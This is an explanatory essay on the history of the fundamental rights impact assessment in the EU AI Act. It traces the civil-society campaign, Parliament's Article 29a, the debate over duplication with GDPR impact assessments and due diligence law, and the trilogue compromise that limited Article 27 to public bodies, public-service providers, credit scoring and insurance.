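# The fundamental rights impact assessment in the negotiation of the EU AI Act

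## How the assessment entered Parliament's draft

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a study of how an organisation's use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system may affect people's fundamental rights, carried out before that use begins. In the European Union, these are the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, privacy, fair trial and social protection. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include this duty. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, after a campaign by civil-society groups, in a much wider form than the one that became law.

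The Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission's plan would ban systems with "unacceptable" risks, allow high-risk systems on the market under strict conditions, and impose only light transparency duties on limited-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It includes software that ranks job applicants and software that helps an office decide who receives a public benefit.

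A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity and under its own authority. The Commission called this party the "user" in its 2021 text. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The Commission proposes a law of this kind, and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. Voters elect the members of Parliament (MEPs), while the Council represents the governments of the member states. Each settles on its own version, and then the three institutions work out a single text in closed negotiations known as a trilogue. Inside Parliament, the work starts in committee. Rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, write a draft report, other members table amendments, and the political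 groups bargain over them. The committee's version then goes to the full Parliament, the plenary. The internal market and civil liberties committees shared the AI Act, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as co-rapporteurs.

### What the Commission asked of users

Article 29 of the Commission's proposal set out the duties of users of high-risk systems. It required them to follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data under their control was relevant to the system's purpose, and keep the system's automatic logs. They also had to monitor the system and, if they came to think it presented a risk, stop using it and tell the provider or distributor. Where data protection law already required a data protection impact assessment, they had to use the provider's information in preparing it. The article did not require users to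 assess beforehand whom the system would affect and how.

The proposal placed most obligations on providers, who had to meet technical requirements and demonstrate this through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, providers carried out the assessment themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a 2022 paper by the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight partner organisations, said both that providers assessed their own compliance and that users had "minimal obligations".

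The imbalance follows from the kind of law the Commission chose. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes the Act as essentially product safety regulation. Such regulation focuses on a product's condition when it reaches the market, which suits products such as pressure cookers. Mantelero argues that the Commission stressed the protection of fundamental rights but did not build it adequately into its risk scheme.

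### The campaigners' case

EDRi and its partners argued that part of the danger in a high-risk system comes from its design, but a significant part comes from how and for what purpose people use it. A provider carries out its check before it can know everywhere the system will be used, so the check can find technical faults but will miss harms that arise only in a particular setting. They argued that the user should have to examine that setting because the user knows it.

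The coalition gave the example of a face-authentication system, which checks people's identity from their faces. Such a system may satisfy every technical requirement in the Act. But the coalition wrote that installing it in a specific shopping centre may still amount to disproportionate surveillance, conflict with data protection and non-discrimination law, and make people wary of exercising their rights. Even if the software is unchanged, its effects depend on who walks past the camera and what the operator does with the result.

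The example is a little awkward for the campaigners, because the operator they describe may already be breaking existing law. In that case, an assessment would mostly change the timing, since someone would have to look for the breach before the cameras were switched on rather than after a shopper complained. Whether data protection law already required operators to do this became a separate dispute. The argument is stronger where the harm spreads over a whole group or neighbourhood and no individual has an obvious claim. The coalition had such cases in mind when it spoke of structural harms and of economic or environmental shifts that technical requirements on providers could not prevent.

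EDRi and its partners also warned that if the law assumed providers could fix every problem, large technology firms would end up setting the terms on which people receive public services, whether or not those firms had the expertise or any interest in protecting rights. The coalition wanted users to publish their assessments so that affected people and watchdog groups could challenge systems they would otherwise never hear of.

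One could object that users understand the setting in which a system is used but not the system itself. A town hall that buys a fraud-detection system, for example, may have little idea how it weighs the data. The coalition partly addressed this objection in EDRi's longer working draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, where users would base the assessment on the information that providers had to give them under Article 13 of the proposal. The quality of the assessment would then depend on the quality of that information, and no division of labour between users and providers could entirely remove this dependence.

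### Older models

Mantelero traces the idea to the human rights impact assessment, which companies have used for years to identify and address the harm a project may do to people's rights. The United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights helped to establish the practice. A 2014 assessment, for example, covered the Bisha mine in Eritrea. Companies have mostly turned to these assessments after trouble had started, and have been free to choose which recommendations to follow. A legal duty to assess before use differs in both respects.

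In their papers on the amendments, the campaigners pointed to a closer model from the Netherlands. Utrecht University had developed the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA, "impact assessment for human rights and algorithms") for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. The English edition, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment* (2022), presents it as a discussion and decision-making tool for government organisations. A team works through four parts: why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and what kind of algorithm it will use, how it will use the algorithm, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The ministry wanted a legal adviser, the project leader and an expert in the field of application to take part in all four. Dialogic, a firm that later worked with the university on a new version, says on its page *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten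 en Algoritmes (IAMA)* that the tool is meant to prevent hasty deployment without a thorough look at the consequences.

The coalition overstated this precedent when it wrote that IAMA "requires public authorities to conduct impact assessments". *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), a study of 15 projects in which Dutch government organisations tried the tool, says that an organisation *can* use IAMA when it considers developing, buying or using an algorithm. The Dutch experience therefore showed that public bodies could do such an assessment, but it offered much less evidence about what happens when a law makes reluctant organisations, including private companies, do one.

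The precedent was still politically useful because it gave the campaigners an ally inside a national government. Speaking in Brussels on 30 March 2022, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, said that the AI Act required developers to assess certain risks and that privacy law required deployers to assess privacy risks. "But is this enough?" she asked, in the passage that EDRi and its partners quoted. She described the Dutch tool as a broader one, in which everyone involved in the life of an AI system is asked to consider fundamental rights.

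### From the joint statement to the vote

The demand for a fundamental rights impact assessment first reached the EU institutions as one point in a long joint statement. Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act* dates the statement to 30 November 2021 and counts 114 signatories; the list in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* has 115 names, and the total later rose to 123. The signatories wanted every user of a high-risk system to conduct and publish an assessment before each deployment. The user would have to name the groups likely to be affected and consider accessibility for people with disabilities, the environment and the wider public interest. In 2022 EDRi and its partners turned this point into draft legislation, with numbered clauses that an MEP could table unchanged.

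The rapporteurs' draft report of 20 April 2022 did not yet include a fundamental rights impact assessment. It gave users new duties on data quality and human oversight, required public authorities to register the high-risk systems they used, and required users to tell people when a system made or helped make decisions about them. In a joint reply, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition welcomed these additions but called the missing duty "crucial" and pointed out that Dutch members of parliament had already backed mandatory assessments at home.

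Support for an assessment had grown by the time committee members met ten weeks later, on 30 June 2022, to debate some 3,000 amendments. The Socialists and Democrats, Benifei's group, called for an assessment before any use of a high-risk system, and several other groups shared that position, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. "This is a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal," Benifei told the meeting, though the report he had drafted with Tudorache had also left it out.

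The political groups reduce thousands of amendments to one text by negotiating compromise amendments, each of which replaces several rival proposals. By 11 January 2023, as part of these negotiations, the co-rapporteurs were discussing a version of the assessment that covered geographical scope, risks for particular groups, environmental impact and conformity with existing law, according to Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact assessment*. All four subjects were in the coalition's draft. In a further statement that April, ARTICLE 19's *European Parliament*, the campaigners asked that users also involve civil society and affected people in the assessment.

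On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted their text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. On 14 June the plenary adopted the committees' version without further changes, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Both votes were on the whole package, so they are little evidence of support for the assessment itself. Neither Parliament's press release on the committee vote, European Parliament's *AI Act*, nor its official summary of the plenary vote, European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), mentions the duty to carry out an assessment. The visible dispute in June was over facial recognition, where the centre-right European People's Party tried at the last minute to add exceptions to a ban.

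Parliament applied the new duty to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. In the same vote, it widened the duty by adding more systems to the list, including those that help decide who is eligible for health and life insurance, those that detect cheating in tests, and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.

### How much of the coalition's draft survived

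*Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) on the day of the vote, called the result a success of civil society. ECNL was one of the groups behind the draft amendments, and advocacy groups have every reason to claim success, but readers can check this claim by comparing those amendments with Parliament's text.

The coalition's working draft lists eight items that an assessment must contain, and a separate article requires users first to define the people likely to be affected. Parliament's Article 29a, in the version of June 2023, has nine items, eight of which correspond to something in the coalition's draft. The items on the system's purpose, its "intended geographic and temporal scope" and the categories of people affected are almost identical in wording. The others cover the same subjects more concisely. Parliament dropped the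 item on any other harm to the public interest and some details, such as a check against accessibility law and an estimate of how well the planned remedies would work. It added an item on how the deployer would organise oversight, complaints and redress. Parliament also kept some of the rules around the list, including the six weeks that outside bodies would have to respond.

Parliament's text matches the coalition's earlier list so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation. The support of the Social Democrats and other groups from mid-2022 probably did more than any drafting to win a majority for the text. The coalition had wanted all users to publish their results and to repeat the assessment for each new deployment. MEPs narrowed both demands even before the member states had their say. Parliament asked for a published summary only from public authorities and certain undertakings,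 and tied the duty to first use.

### Later steps

- **14 June 2023:** Parliament, the Council and the Commission scheduled their first trilogue meeting for the evening of the plenary vote, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.
- **15 November 2023:** With negotiations still under way, Benifei declared that Parliament would not give way on fundamental rights, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.
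- **21 January 2024:** The negotiated text reached the final draft reproduced in Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024). Parliament's two committees later approved the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to European Interest.
- **13 March 2024:** The plenary voted on the agreed text.
- **13 June 2024:** The Act took its official date as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.
- **12 July 2024:** The EU published the Act, the Council of the European Union's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024).

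## Whether existing law already required the assessment

Opponents of Article 29a, Parliament's June 2023 version of the duty, objected that it repeated work the law already demanded. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, wrote that October that the proposed assessment, "whilst well-intentioned, is merely duplicative and should be rejected". Member states leaned the same way. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*, a legal blog post from November 2023, the Council offered Parliament three alternatives. One confined the assessment to matters that other chapters of the Act did not already deal with, and another folded it into the other requirements for high-risk systems. (All three also spared private companies, on the ground that a forthcoming directive on corporate due diligence would bind them to something similar.)

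A lawyer who set out to rebut the objection gave a fuller version of it. Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, wrote a legal opinion at the agency AWO for Avaaz, a campaign group that wanted the duty in the Act. The opinion answers three claims, which Lawrence-Archer took from the client's instructions and attributed only to unnamed "others":

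- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already makes organisations assess risks to people's rights.
- Article 9 of the draft AI Act makes providers run a risk management system, which will catch risks to fundamental rights.
- Draft Articles 61 to 63 make companies monitor their systems and report serious incidents, and make authorities supervise the market, so nobody needs to predict the harm beforehand.

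### How a data protection impact assessment works

Most of the argument was about the GDPR. Its Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a "high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An employer or benefits office that uses an AI system on people's data is usually both the controller and the deployer.

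The controller must do the assessment before the processing starts. It must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, and set out measures against those risks. If the assessment shows that the risk would be high without such measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can stop the processing. Otherwise, the controller does not have to tell the authority about the assessment. It has to seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and it does not have to publish anything.

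The objection is strongest on the wording of Article 35, which refers to "rights and freedoms" and not to privacy alone. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, advised that the phrase mainly concerns data protection and privacy but may also involve free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. Lawrence-Archer also found counterparts in the GDPR for most of the items on Parliament's list. A bank that followed Article 35 as written would therefore already have covered much of what Article 29a requires. Even the campaigners' later joint analysis, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), accepts that a good DPIA should look into all fundamental rights.

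People could still dispute whether the GDPR requires an assessment for every high-risk use of AI, and whether organisations do in practice what the broad wording suggests.

### Uses that escape the GDPR duty

Lawrence-Archer imagines a police force that uses an AI system to decide where to send patrols, based only on fully anonymised statistics on reported crime. The system sends more officers to the areas where arrests leading to convictions for minor drug possession have been most common, and these areas also have a larger share of ethnic minority residents than the country as a whole. People there face more policing because earlier policing was heavier, which puts their rights to liberty and non-discrimination at risk. But the system processes no personal data, so Article 35 does not apply.

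In another example, an employer uses AI to schedule job interviews. The system handles personal data, but scheduling is unlikely to create a high risk in the GDPR's sense, so the employer needs no DPIA. Under the Commission's draft, however, any system intended for recruitment was high-risk. The example shows that "high risk" means different things in the two laws, but it is weak support for the new duty, since a critic could reply that an employer who only schedules interviews with AI should not have to write an assessment.

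The opinion also overstates the scope of the duty Parliament proposed. In its comparison table, deployers must assess every system that is high-risk under Article 6, which would include AI in regulated products. But Article 29a, which Lawrence-Archer reprints in an annex, covered only the Annex III uses outside critical infrastructure. Half of the opinion's examples of gaps in the GDPR therefore fall outside the duty.

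| Example in the opinion | Does the GDPR require a DPIA? | Did Parliament's Article 29a cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police patrols from anonymised crime data | No | Uncertain: Annex III includes policing, but its entries mostly concern the assessment of individuals |
| Predicting where migrants' boats will need help | No | Probably, as border management |
| Scheduling job interviews | Probably not | Doubtful: Annex III includes recruitment, but Parliament also required a significant risk of harm |
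| Rail fares that change with demand | No | No: not an Annex III use |
| Navigation that sends cars through quiet streets | Perhaps, but not for the residents | No: at most a product component or critical infrastructure |
| Safety component in personal watercraft | No | No: a regulated product |

So some uses would have required an assessment only under the new duty, but fewer than the opinion suggests. Most Annex III systems sort individual people, such as applicants, pupils, claimants or borrowers, which they can hardly do without personal data. For these systems, the case for a separate assessment has to rest on what a DPIA covers in practice.

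### What organisations look at in practice

Lawrence-Archer argued that DPIAs concentrate on privacy and security, citing guidance that controllers are likely to follow. The French data protection authority explains risk with the example of an employee who takes a bribe from a competitor and accesses customer files. A Dutch government page presents the assessment as a way to prevent or limit a privacy breach. The Irish authority gives examples such as improper disclosure and keeping data too long, and does not mention discrimination by biased algorithms.

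Lawrence-Archer acknowledges that three pieces of guidance are limited evidence for all of Europe. Because controllers rarely publish their assessments, and courts and regulators rarely examine the contents, the opinion could not prove that the assessments neglect other rights. The same secrecy made it just as hard for opponents to show that existing assessments were adequate. *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI*, Avaaz's brief for the negotiators, omitted Lawrence-Archer's caution. It reported the opinion as confirming that the GDPR would not cover AI beyond data, privacy and security, although Lawrence-Archer had called it "well arguable" that a DPIA should include fundamental rights.

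Mantelero, who has studied such assessments, similarly finds that they address other rights minimally and usually poorly. He adds that even a diligent controller who examines, say, discrimination within a DPIA tends to justify the final decision using the categories of data protection law, which obscures the reasoning about discrimination. A fundamental rights impact assessment examines each right separately, as courts and scholars have defined it.

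An opponent could answer that regulators should improve their guidance and enforce Article 35 properly, which would be simpler than creating a second duty. That might well correct the narrow focus, but it would not add the procedural duties in Parliament's text, where the duplication argument is weakest. Article 29a required all deployers except small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to notify the authority, whether or not they had found a high risk. The summary that some deployers had to publish had no counterpart in the GDPR either. A deployer that could not produce a plan to mitigate the harm had to refrain from using the system, whereas under the GDPR the authority has to intervene. Lawrence-Archer noted that these advantages depended on the final drafting.

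### Providers' checks and incident reports

Article 9 of the draft Act told providers to identify the risks of a high-risk system and reduce them to a level they judged acceptable. Parliament's amendments named fundamental rights among those risks, which strengthened the claim that providers would already cover them. Lawrence-Archer agreed that the amendments would help but, like the campaigners in 2022, denied that a provider could foresee every setting in which its system would be used. For example, a system that predicts people's problem-solving skill does little harm when it sets the starting level of an online game but may do a lot when it sorts applicants for government jobs.

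This example somewhat understates what Article 9 covers, because a provider has to state what its system is for and would know whether it was selling a game feature or a hiring tool. Mantelero's example is better because the purpose stays the same and only the circumstances change. A public authority uses a decision-support system in ordinary times and then in a humanitarian emergency, when everyone is under stress, the data get worse, staff interact badly with the system, and biases grow. Similarly, a health screening system may work as designed and still produce more false results because a clinic feeds it readings from poor diagnostic instruments. Article 9(3) of the adopted Act limits the provider's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The clinic can replace its instruments, which the provider does not control.

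Mantelero treats the two checks as related. He reads Article 9 as also requiring an assessment of fundamental rights, and he criticises the Act for not clearly requiring providers to pass their findings to deployers.

The claim about Articles 61 to 63 is easier to answer because everything they require happens after the system is in use. Providers would collect data on how their systems performed, companies would report serious incidents that breached fundamental rights law, and authorities would supervise compliance. Lawrence-Archer argued that strict preventive measures are justified because people find it hard to get redress after their rights are violated. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the incident, and a rejected job applicant seldom knows how the software ranked the other applicants. These reports could improve later assessments by giving deployers real failures to learn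 from.

### Cost and expertise

A person could accept all these replies and still oppose the duty as too expensive or too difficult. A Wolters Kluwer post reported that the Council and many other critics feared the extra burden would deter companies from using AI in Europe, holding back competition and innovation. The post added that a deployer has to understand the risks of a complex system and then judge what they mean for a range of rights, and many organisations may lack the skill to do either.

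Avaaz replied that deployers would build on the provider's assessment and would need to add only information about the actual setting and the people affected. A deployer that found a problem could ask the provider to fix it, change how it used the system, or stop feeding in data likely to cause a particular bias. Avaaz also expected savings from avoiding lawsuits and reputational damage, and cited a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets who had told the Commission that such assessments would reduce exposure to liability. It did not estimate what an assessment would cost, so the brief does not show whether the savings would exceed the cost. To limit the burden, Avaaz was willing to restrict the duty to the highest-risk uses, such as medicine, policing and border control.

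Its evidence included a September 2023 poll of 800 people who worked in Spanish SMEs. About a third already used or developed AI at work. Of those polled, 85.2% agreed that the law should require all companies to assess fundamental rights before deploying high-risk AI, and 12.7% saw no benefit in such an assessment. Respondents picked benefits from a list that Avaaz had drawn up, and the most popular, at 44.5%, was help with long-term planning.

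These figures are weak evidence about cost. Avaaz was campaigning for the duty, and its brief doesn't give the full wording of the questions or explain how respondents were chosen. The respondents worked in small firms but would not necessarily pay for the assessment or carry it out, and nothing in the brief suggests that they were told how much work it involved. Of those in favour, 47.8% said they would want help from the Commission or a regulator when they began, which supports the critics.

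### How the texts settled the overlap

Parliament had expected some duplication. Article 29a(6) required deployers who already had to conduct a DPIA to carry out the two assessments together and publish the DPIA as an addendum. This would have saved some effort, but it would also have made public a document that the GDPR allows organisations to keep private. Wolters Kluwer found the drafting unclear, because a company with no other duty to publish its fundamental rights assessment might have had to do so simply because it also had to conduct a DPIA.

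The adopted Act dropped the addendum. In its 2024 wording, Article 27(4) provided that where a DPIA already met any of the article's obligations, the fundamental rights impact assessment "shall complement" it. The legislators thus accepted that the two assessments overlap, but did not let one replace the other. They did not explain how much a deployer could leave out of the fundamental rights assessment.

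The European Parliament and Council changed the paragraph in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the AI Act. The new version removes the "complement" wording and allows deployers to cross-refer to the relevant sections of their DPIA or copy parts of it into the new assessment. The AI Office must include the same option in its template. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, give no reason for this change. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* prints the new and old versions one after the other, so readers can easily miss that the old sentence has gone.

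The duplication argument had returned in a stronger form during these talks. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that some companies or industry groups wanted to abolish the assessment and that negotiators nearly let the DPIA replace it. ECNL welcomed the final rule, which it had recommended in a guide for deployers. EDRi and its partners, including ECNL, were warier in their joint analysis. They accepted cross-references where the DPIA actually covers the point, but feared that deployers would claim it covered everything and skip the rest of the assessment.

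The new paragraph allows a cross-reference to the DPIA only for an obligation that the DPIA already meets. If a benefits office's DPIA covers data leaks and storage periods but not the claimants its system may wrongly flag, the office must still assess the risk to those claimants. It must also send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, where an official can check whether the cited pages answer the template's questions.

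## Who has to carry out the assessment

Parliament's Article 29a of June 2023 required every deployer, public or private, to assess any Annex III system outside critical infrastructure before first using it. The duty would have applied to a ministry, a bank and a temp agency alike. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, describes that text as covering all deployers of high-risk systems. This is right about the deployers but overstates the range of systems, because Parliament had left out AI in regulated products.

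The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment and relied on the GDPR instead, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*. CDT (the Center for Democracy and Technology) reported that on 29 June 2023 Spain asked governments for their positions on several disputed points, including the assessment. Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency two days later and with it the job of negotiating for the member states. One option for a working-party meeting on 5 July was to move closer to Parliament's position but drop the six-week consultation of outside bodies.

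On 10 July, eight days before the next trilogue, the presidency asked member states in writing whether they could be flexible on the assessment and on measures to support innovation. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported in its headline that the Council might agree "subject to adjustments".

The largest adjustment concerned private companies. On 13 October the presidency circulated three discussion papers, one of them on fundamental rights, according to the news site Euractiv (2023). Wolters Kluwer described the three options that the Council put to Parliament that autumn:

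- Deployers would carry out a reduced version of Parliament's assessment. They could work with the provider to fill gaps in the instructions, and they would notify the national authority.
- Deployers would send information to the market surveillance authority on a template, such as an online form.
- The assessment would have no article of its own and would merge with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

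All three applied only to public authorities. Eurocadres' *AI Act being blunted?*, a comment by a European trade union body for professionals and managers, also reported a presidency proposal to shift the assessment from workplaces to developers. That would have gone against the campaigners' original argument that a developer cannot see the setting in which an employer will use its system.

### The due diligence argument

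In July the Council had cited the GDPR, which binds both public bodies and companies, as its reason for having no assessment. It gave a different reason for exempting only companies, arguing that they would "have to comply with similar obligations under the upcoming Due Diligence Directive". Wolters Kluwer quoted these words without naming the document they came from.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their chains of business partners, and to act on what they find. For some firms, this duty overlapped with the fundamental rights impact assessment. A very large employer whose hiring software unfairly rejected women, for example, would have to address that harm under the directive because it occurred in the company's own operations.

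But the directive applies only to companies above a certain size, and most are too small. The Commission's 2022 proposal mainly covered EU companies with more than 500 employees and more than €150 million in worldwide turnover, with lower thresholds for sectors such as textiles and mining. A recruitment agency with 200 staff would not have been covered. The argument also relied on a law that did not yet exist. Negotiators reached their deal on the directive on 14 December 2023, six days after the deal on the AI Act.

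The directive's scope then narrowed twice. As adopted in June 2024, it covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. In December 2025 Parliament and the Council agreed to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and to postpone companies' duties until July 2029. In 2023 the Council could have expected the directive to cover an employer with 3,000 staff, but such an employer now falls outside both the directive and Article 27.

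Even the companies still covered by the directive do not have to assess each AI system before using it. The directive instead requires a continuing review of a company's most serious harms. Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023) raised this objection during the negotiations. It called the directive's requirements "more limited" and warned of a two-track system, in which people's protection would depend on whether a public or a private body used the software.

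### The campaign of autumn 2023

Academics were the first to respond that autumn. Agenda Digitale's *Norma Ue su AI, appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto* printed their appeal of 12 September 2023 in Italian. The first signatory was Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University, co-director of the Brussels Privacy Hub. The second was Mantelero, who had therefore campaigned for the duty before he wrote his study of Article 27. Mireille Hildebrandt, Orla Lynskey and Shoshana Zuboff also signed. By 27 September, more than 150 people had signed, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023).

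The appeal argued for including private deployers because companies that use AI can affect people's rights as heavily as a public office can, and because a common duty would create a level playing field and prevent undue concentrations of power. It proposed that providers assess a product across its possible uses and that deployers add an analysis of their own setting. The burden on each would depend on the risk it introduced and its power to manage that risk, though the appeal did not say how to measure these. This partly answered the complaint about cost, since a small firm with a low-risk use would have less to do.

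More than 60 civil-society organisations followed on 28 September, the date given in European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). In their letter, which appears as Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, they asked for assessments of "all high-risk AI systems" in line with Parliament's Article 29a, although the article itself did not go that far. They compared the duty with the risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act already required of very large online platforms. But most of their reasoning concerned the state. They called assessments by public authorities, including the police, a necessary safeguard for the rule of law. The Council's options would have met much of that demand.

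The same emphasis is clearer in the letter that twelve organisations sent to Benifei and Tudorache on 23 October, the day before a trilogue. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) deals mainly with biometric surveillance, policing, migration and national security. It mentions the assessment once, in a list of achievements to defend, and does not mention private deployers.

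Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, an appeal to the negotiators shortly before the talks ended, focused first on private companies. It said that technology companies were lobbying hard against assessments by private firms, and asked the negotiators to keep the duty to carry out assessments for "all state and private uses" in Annex III. Its twelve signatories included the European Public Service Union and the Future of Life Institute, and it claimed the support of nearly 240,000 people.

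In November, two European networks of public bodies joined in. Equinet represents national equality bodies and ENNHRI represents national human rights institutions, together covering over 60 independent authorities. These authorities handle complaints and bring cases, usually against whoever used a system rather than its developer. For that they need evidence of how the system affected people, which is hard to get when the system is opaque. The two networks argued that assessments would supply this evidence, and that exempting companies would leave authorities without it in a sector the networks called a major source of violations.

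The two sides disagreed here on principle as well as on cost. Gill-Pedro says that a duty aimed mainly at public bodies reflects the position of states as the primary bearers of human rights obligations. That view is compatible with siding with Equinet and ENNHRI, because EU equality law already binds private employers. A company that rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin commits the same legal wrong as a ministry that does so.

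### The December deal

Negotiators announced a political agreement on 8 December 2023 and left the wording to later technical meetings. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* pointed out that there was no finished legal text. AlgorithmWatch nevertheless welcomed the mandatory assessment and credited civil society's "intense advocacy efforts". Member states' ambassadors approved a full text on 2 February 2024.

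Five days later, Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported that the duty now covered deployers "governed by public law", private operators providing public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or insurance-related risk assessment. It argued that this let "the overwhelming majority of private actors off the hook".

Parliament kept a separate article, which the Council's third option would have removed, and brought back some of the private deployers that all three options had excluded. The Council exempted ordinary companies, including nearly all private employers, from the assessment. Two practical features of the Council's options also remained. Deployers notify an authority, as in the first option and Parliament's own text, and they use a template, as in the second option.

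In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2024) uses process tracing to study the Act's passage through the legislative process, reconstructing the sequence of decisions to find out what produced the result. She concludes that the trilogues were the turning point for fundamental rights. Parliament strengthened the safeguards overall, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, where governments were reluctant to hand authority to the EU.

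The scope of the assessment fits the first half of that finding better than the second. Police forces and migration offices are public bodies, so they still have to carry out the assessment, while private recruiters no longer do. Police must complete it before using live facial recognition in public, which Article 5 permits in only a few cases. The Council's influence is visible in the Act's exclusion of systems used exclusively for national security, which means that an intelligence service using one does not have to carry out an assessment.

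It is much harder to establish how the negotiators arrived at this list. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, called the trilogues "secretive". The presidency's note to ambassadors before the October meeting, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), was marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation. Reporters worked from leaked papers, and Verfassungsblog described the result without saying who had proposed which part.

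The choice of credit scoring and insurance is especially hard to explain. Gill-Pedro suggests that a wrong decision in these areas can seriously affect someone's life, but so can losing a job or never getting an interview, and recruitment is also in Annex III. Banks and insurers are used to close supervision and to modelling risk, which may have made the duty easier to accept there. That is a guess, and nobody has published the exchange of offers that would confirm it.

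### Whom Article 27 covers

Article 27(1) applies before the deployment of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with critical infrastructure again excepted. It binds two kinds of deployer for all the remaining uses on the list:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities providing public services.

The obligation also applies to any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Software for detecting financial fraud does not count as credit scoring.

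The Act does not define "public services". Recital 96 states that private entities may provide services of a public nature, and that such entities "are linked to tasks in the public interest", such as in education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. The words "such as" make the list open, but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

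Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* grouped banks and insurers with hospitals and schools as private entities providing services of general interest. Under the adopted text, a private school is covered because of the kind of institution it is, while a bank's duty depends on what it uses the AI system for. A bank that uses AI to rank job applicants normally does not have to carry out an assessment.

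Six cases show how far the versions differ.

| Deployer and use | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's three options | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City benefits office deciding who qualifies for aid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private recruiter ranking applicants | Yes | No | No |
| Private bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motor insurer pricing car policies | No | No | No |
| Private hospital sorting emergency patients | Yes | No | Yes, if it provides a public service |
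| Water utility controlling its supply | No | No | No |

Recruiters are the clearest example of deployers who had to carry out the assessment under the June text but not under the December one. It is less clear what happens when an agency selects staff for a city. If the city runs the software, it is the deployer and must assess it. If the agency runs its own software and sends the city a shortlist, the agency is probably the deployer, and the city could rely on a ranking that nobody had to assess.

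Motor insurers do not have to carry out the assessment under any version of the text, because Annex III does not list car insurance. A company that sells both health and car insurance must therefore assess the system it uses to price health policies but not the one it uses to price car policies, even if both rely on similar predictions about the same customer.

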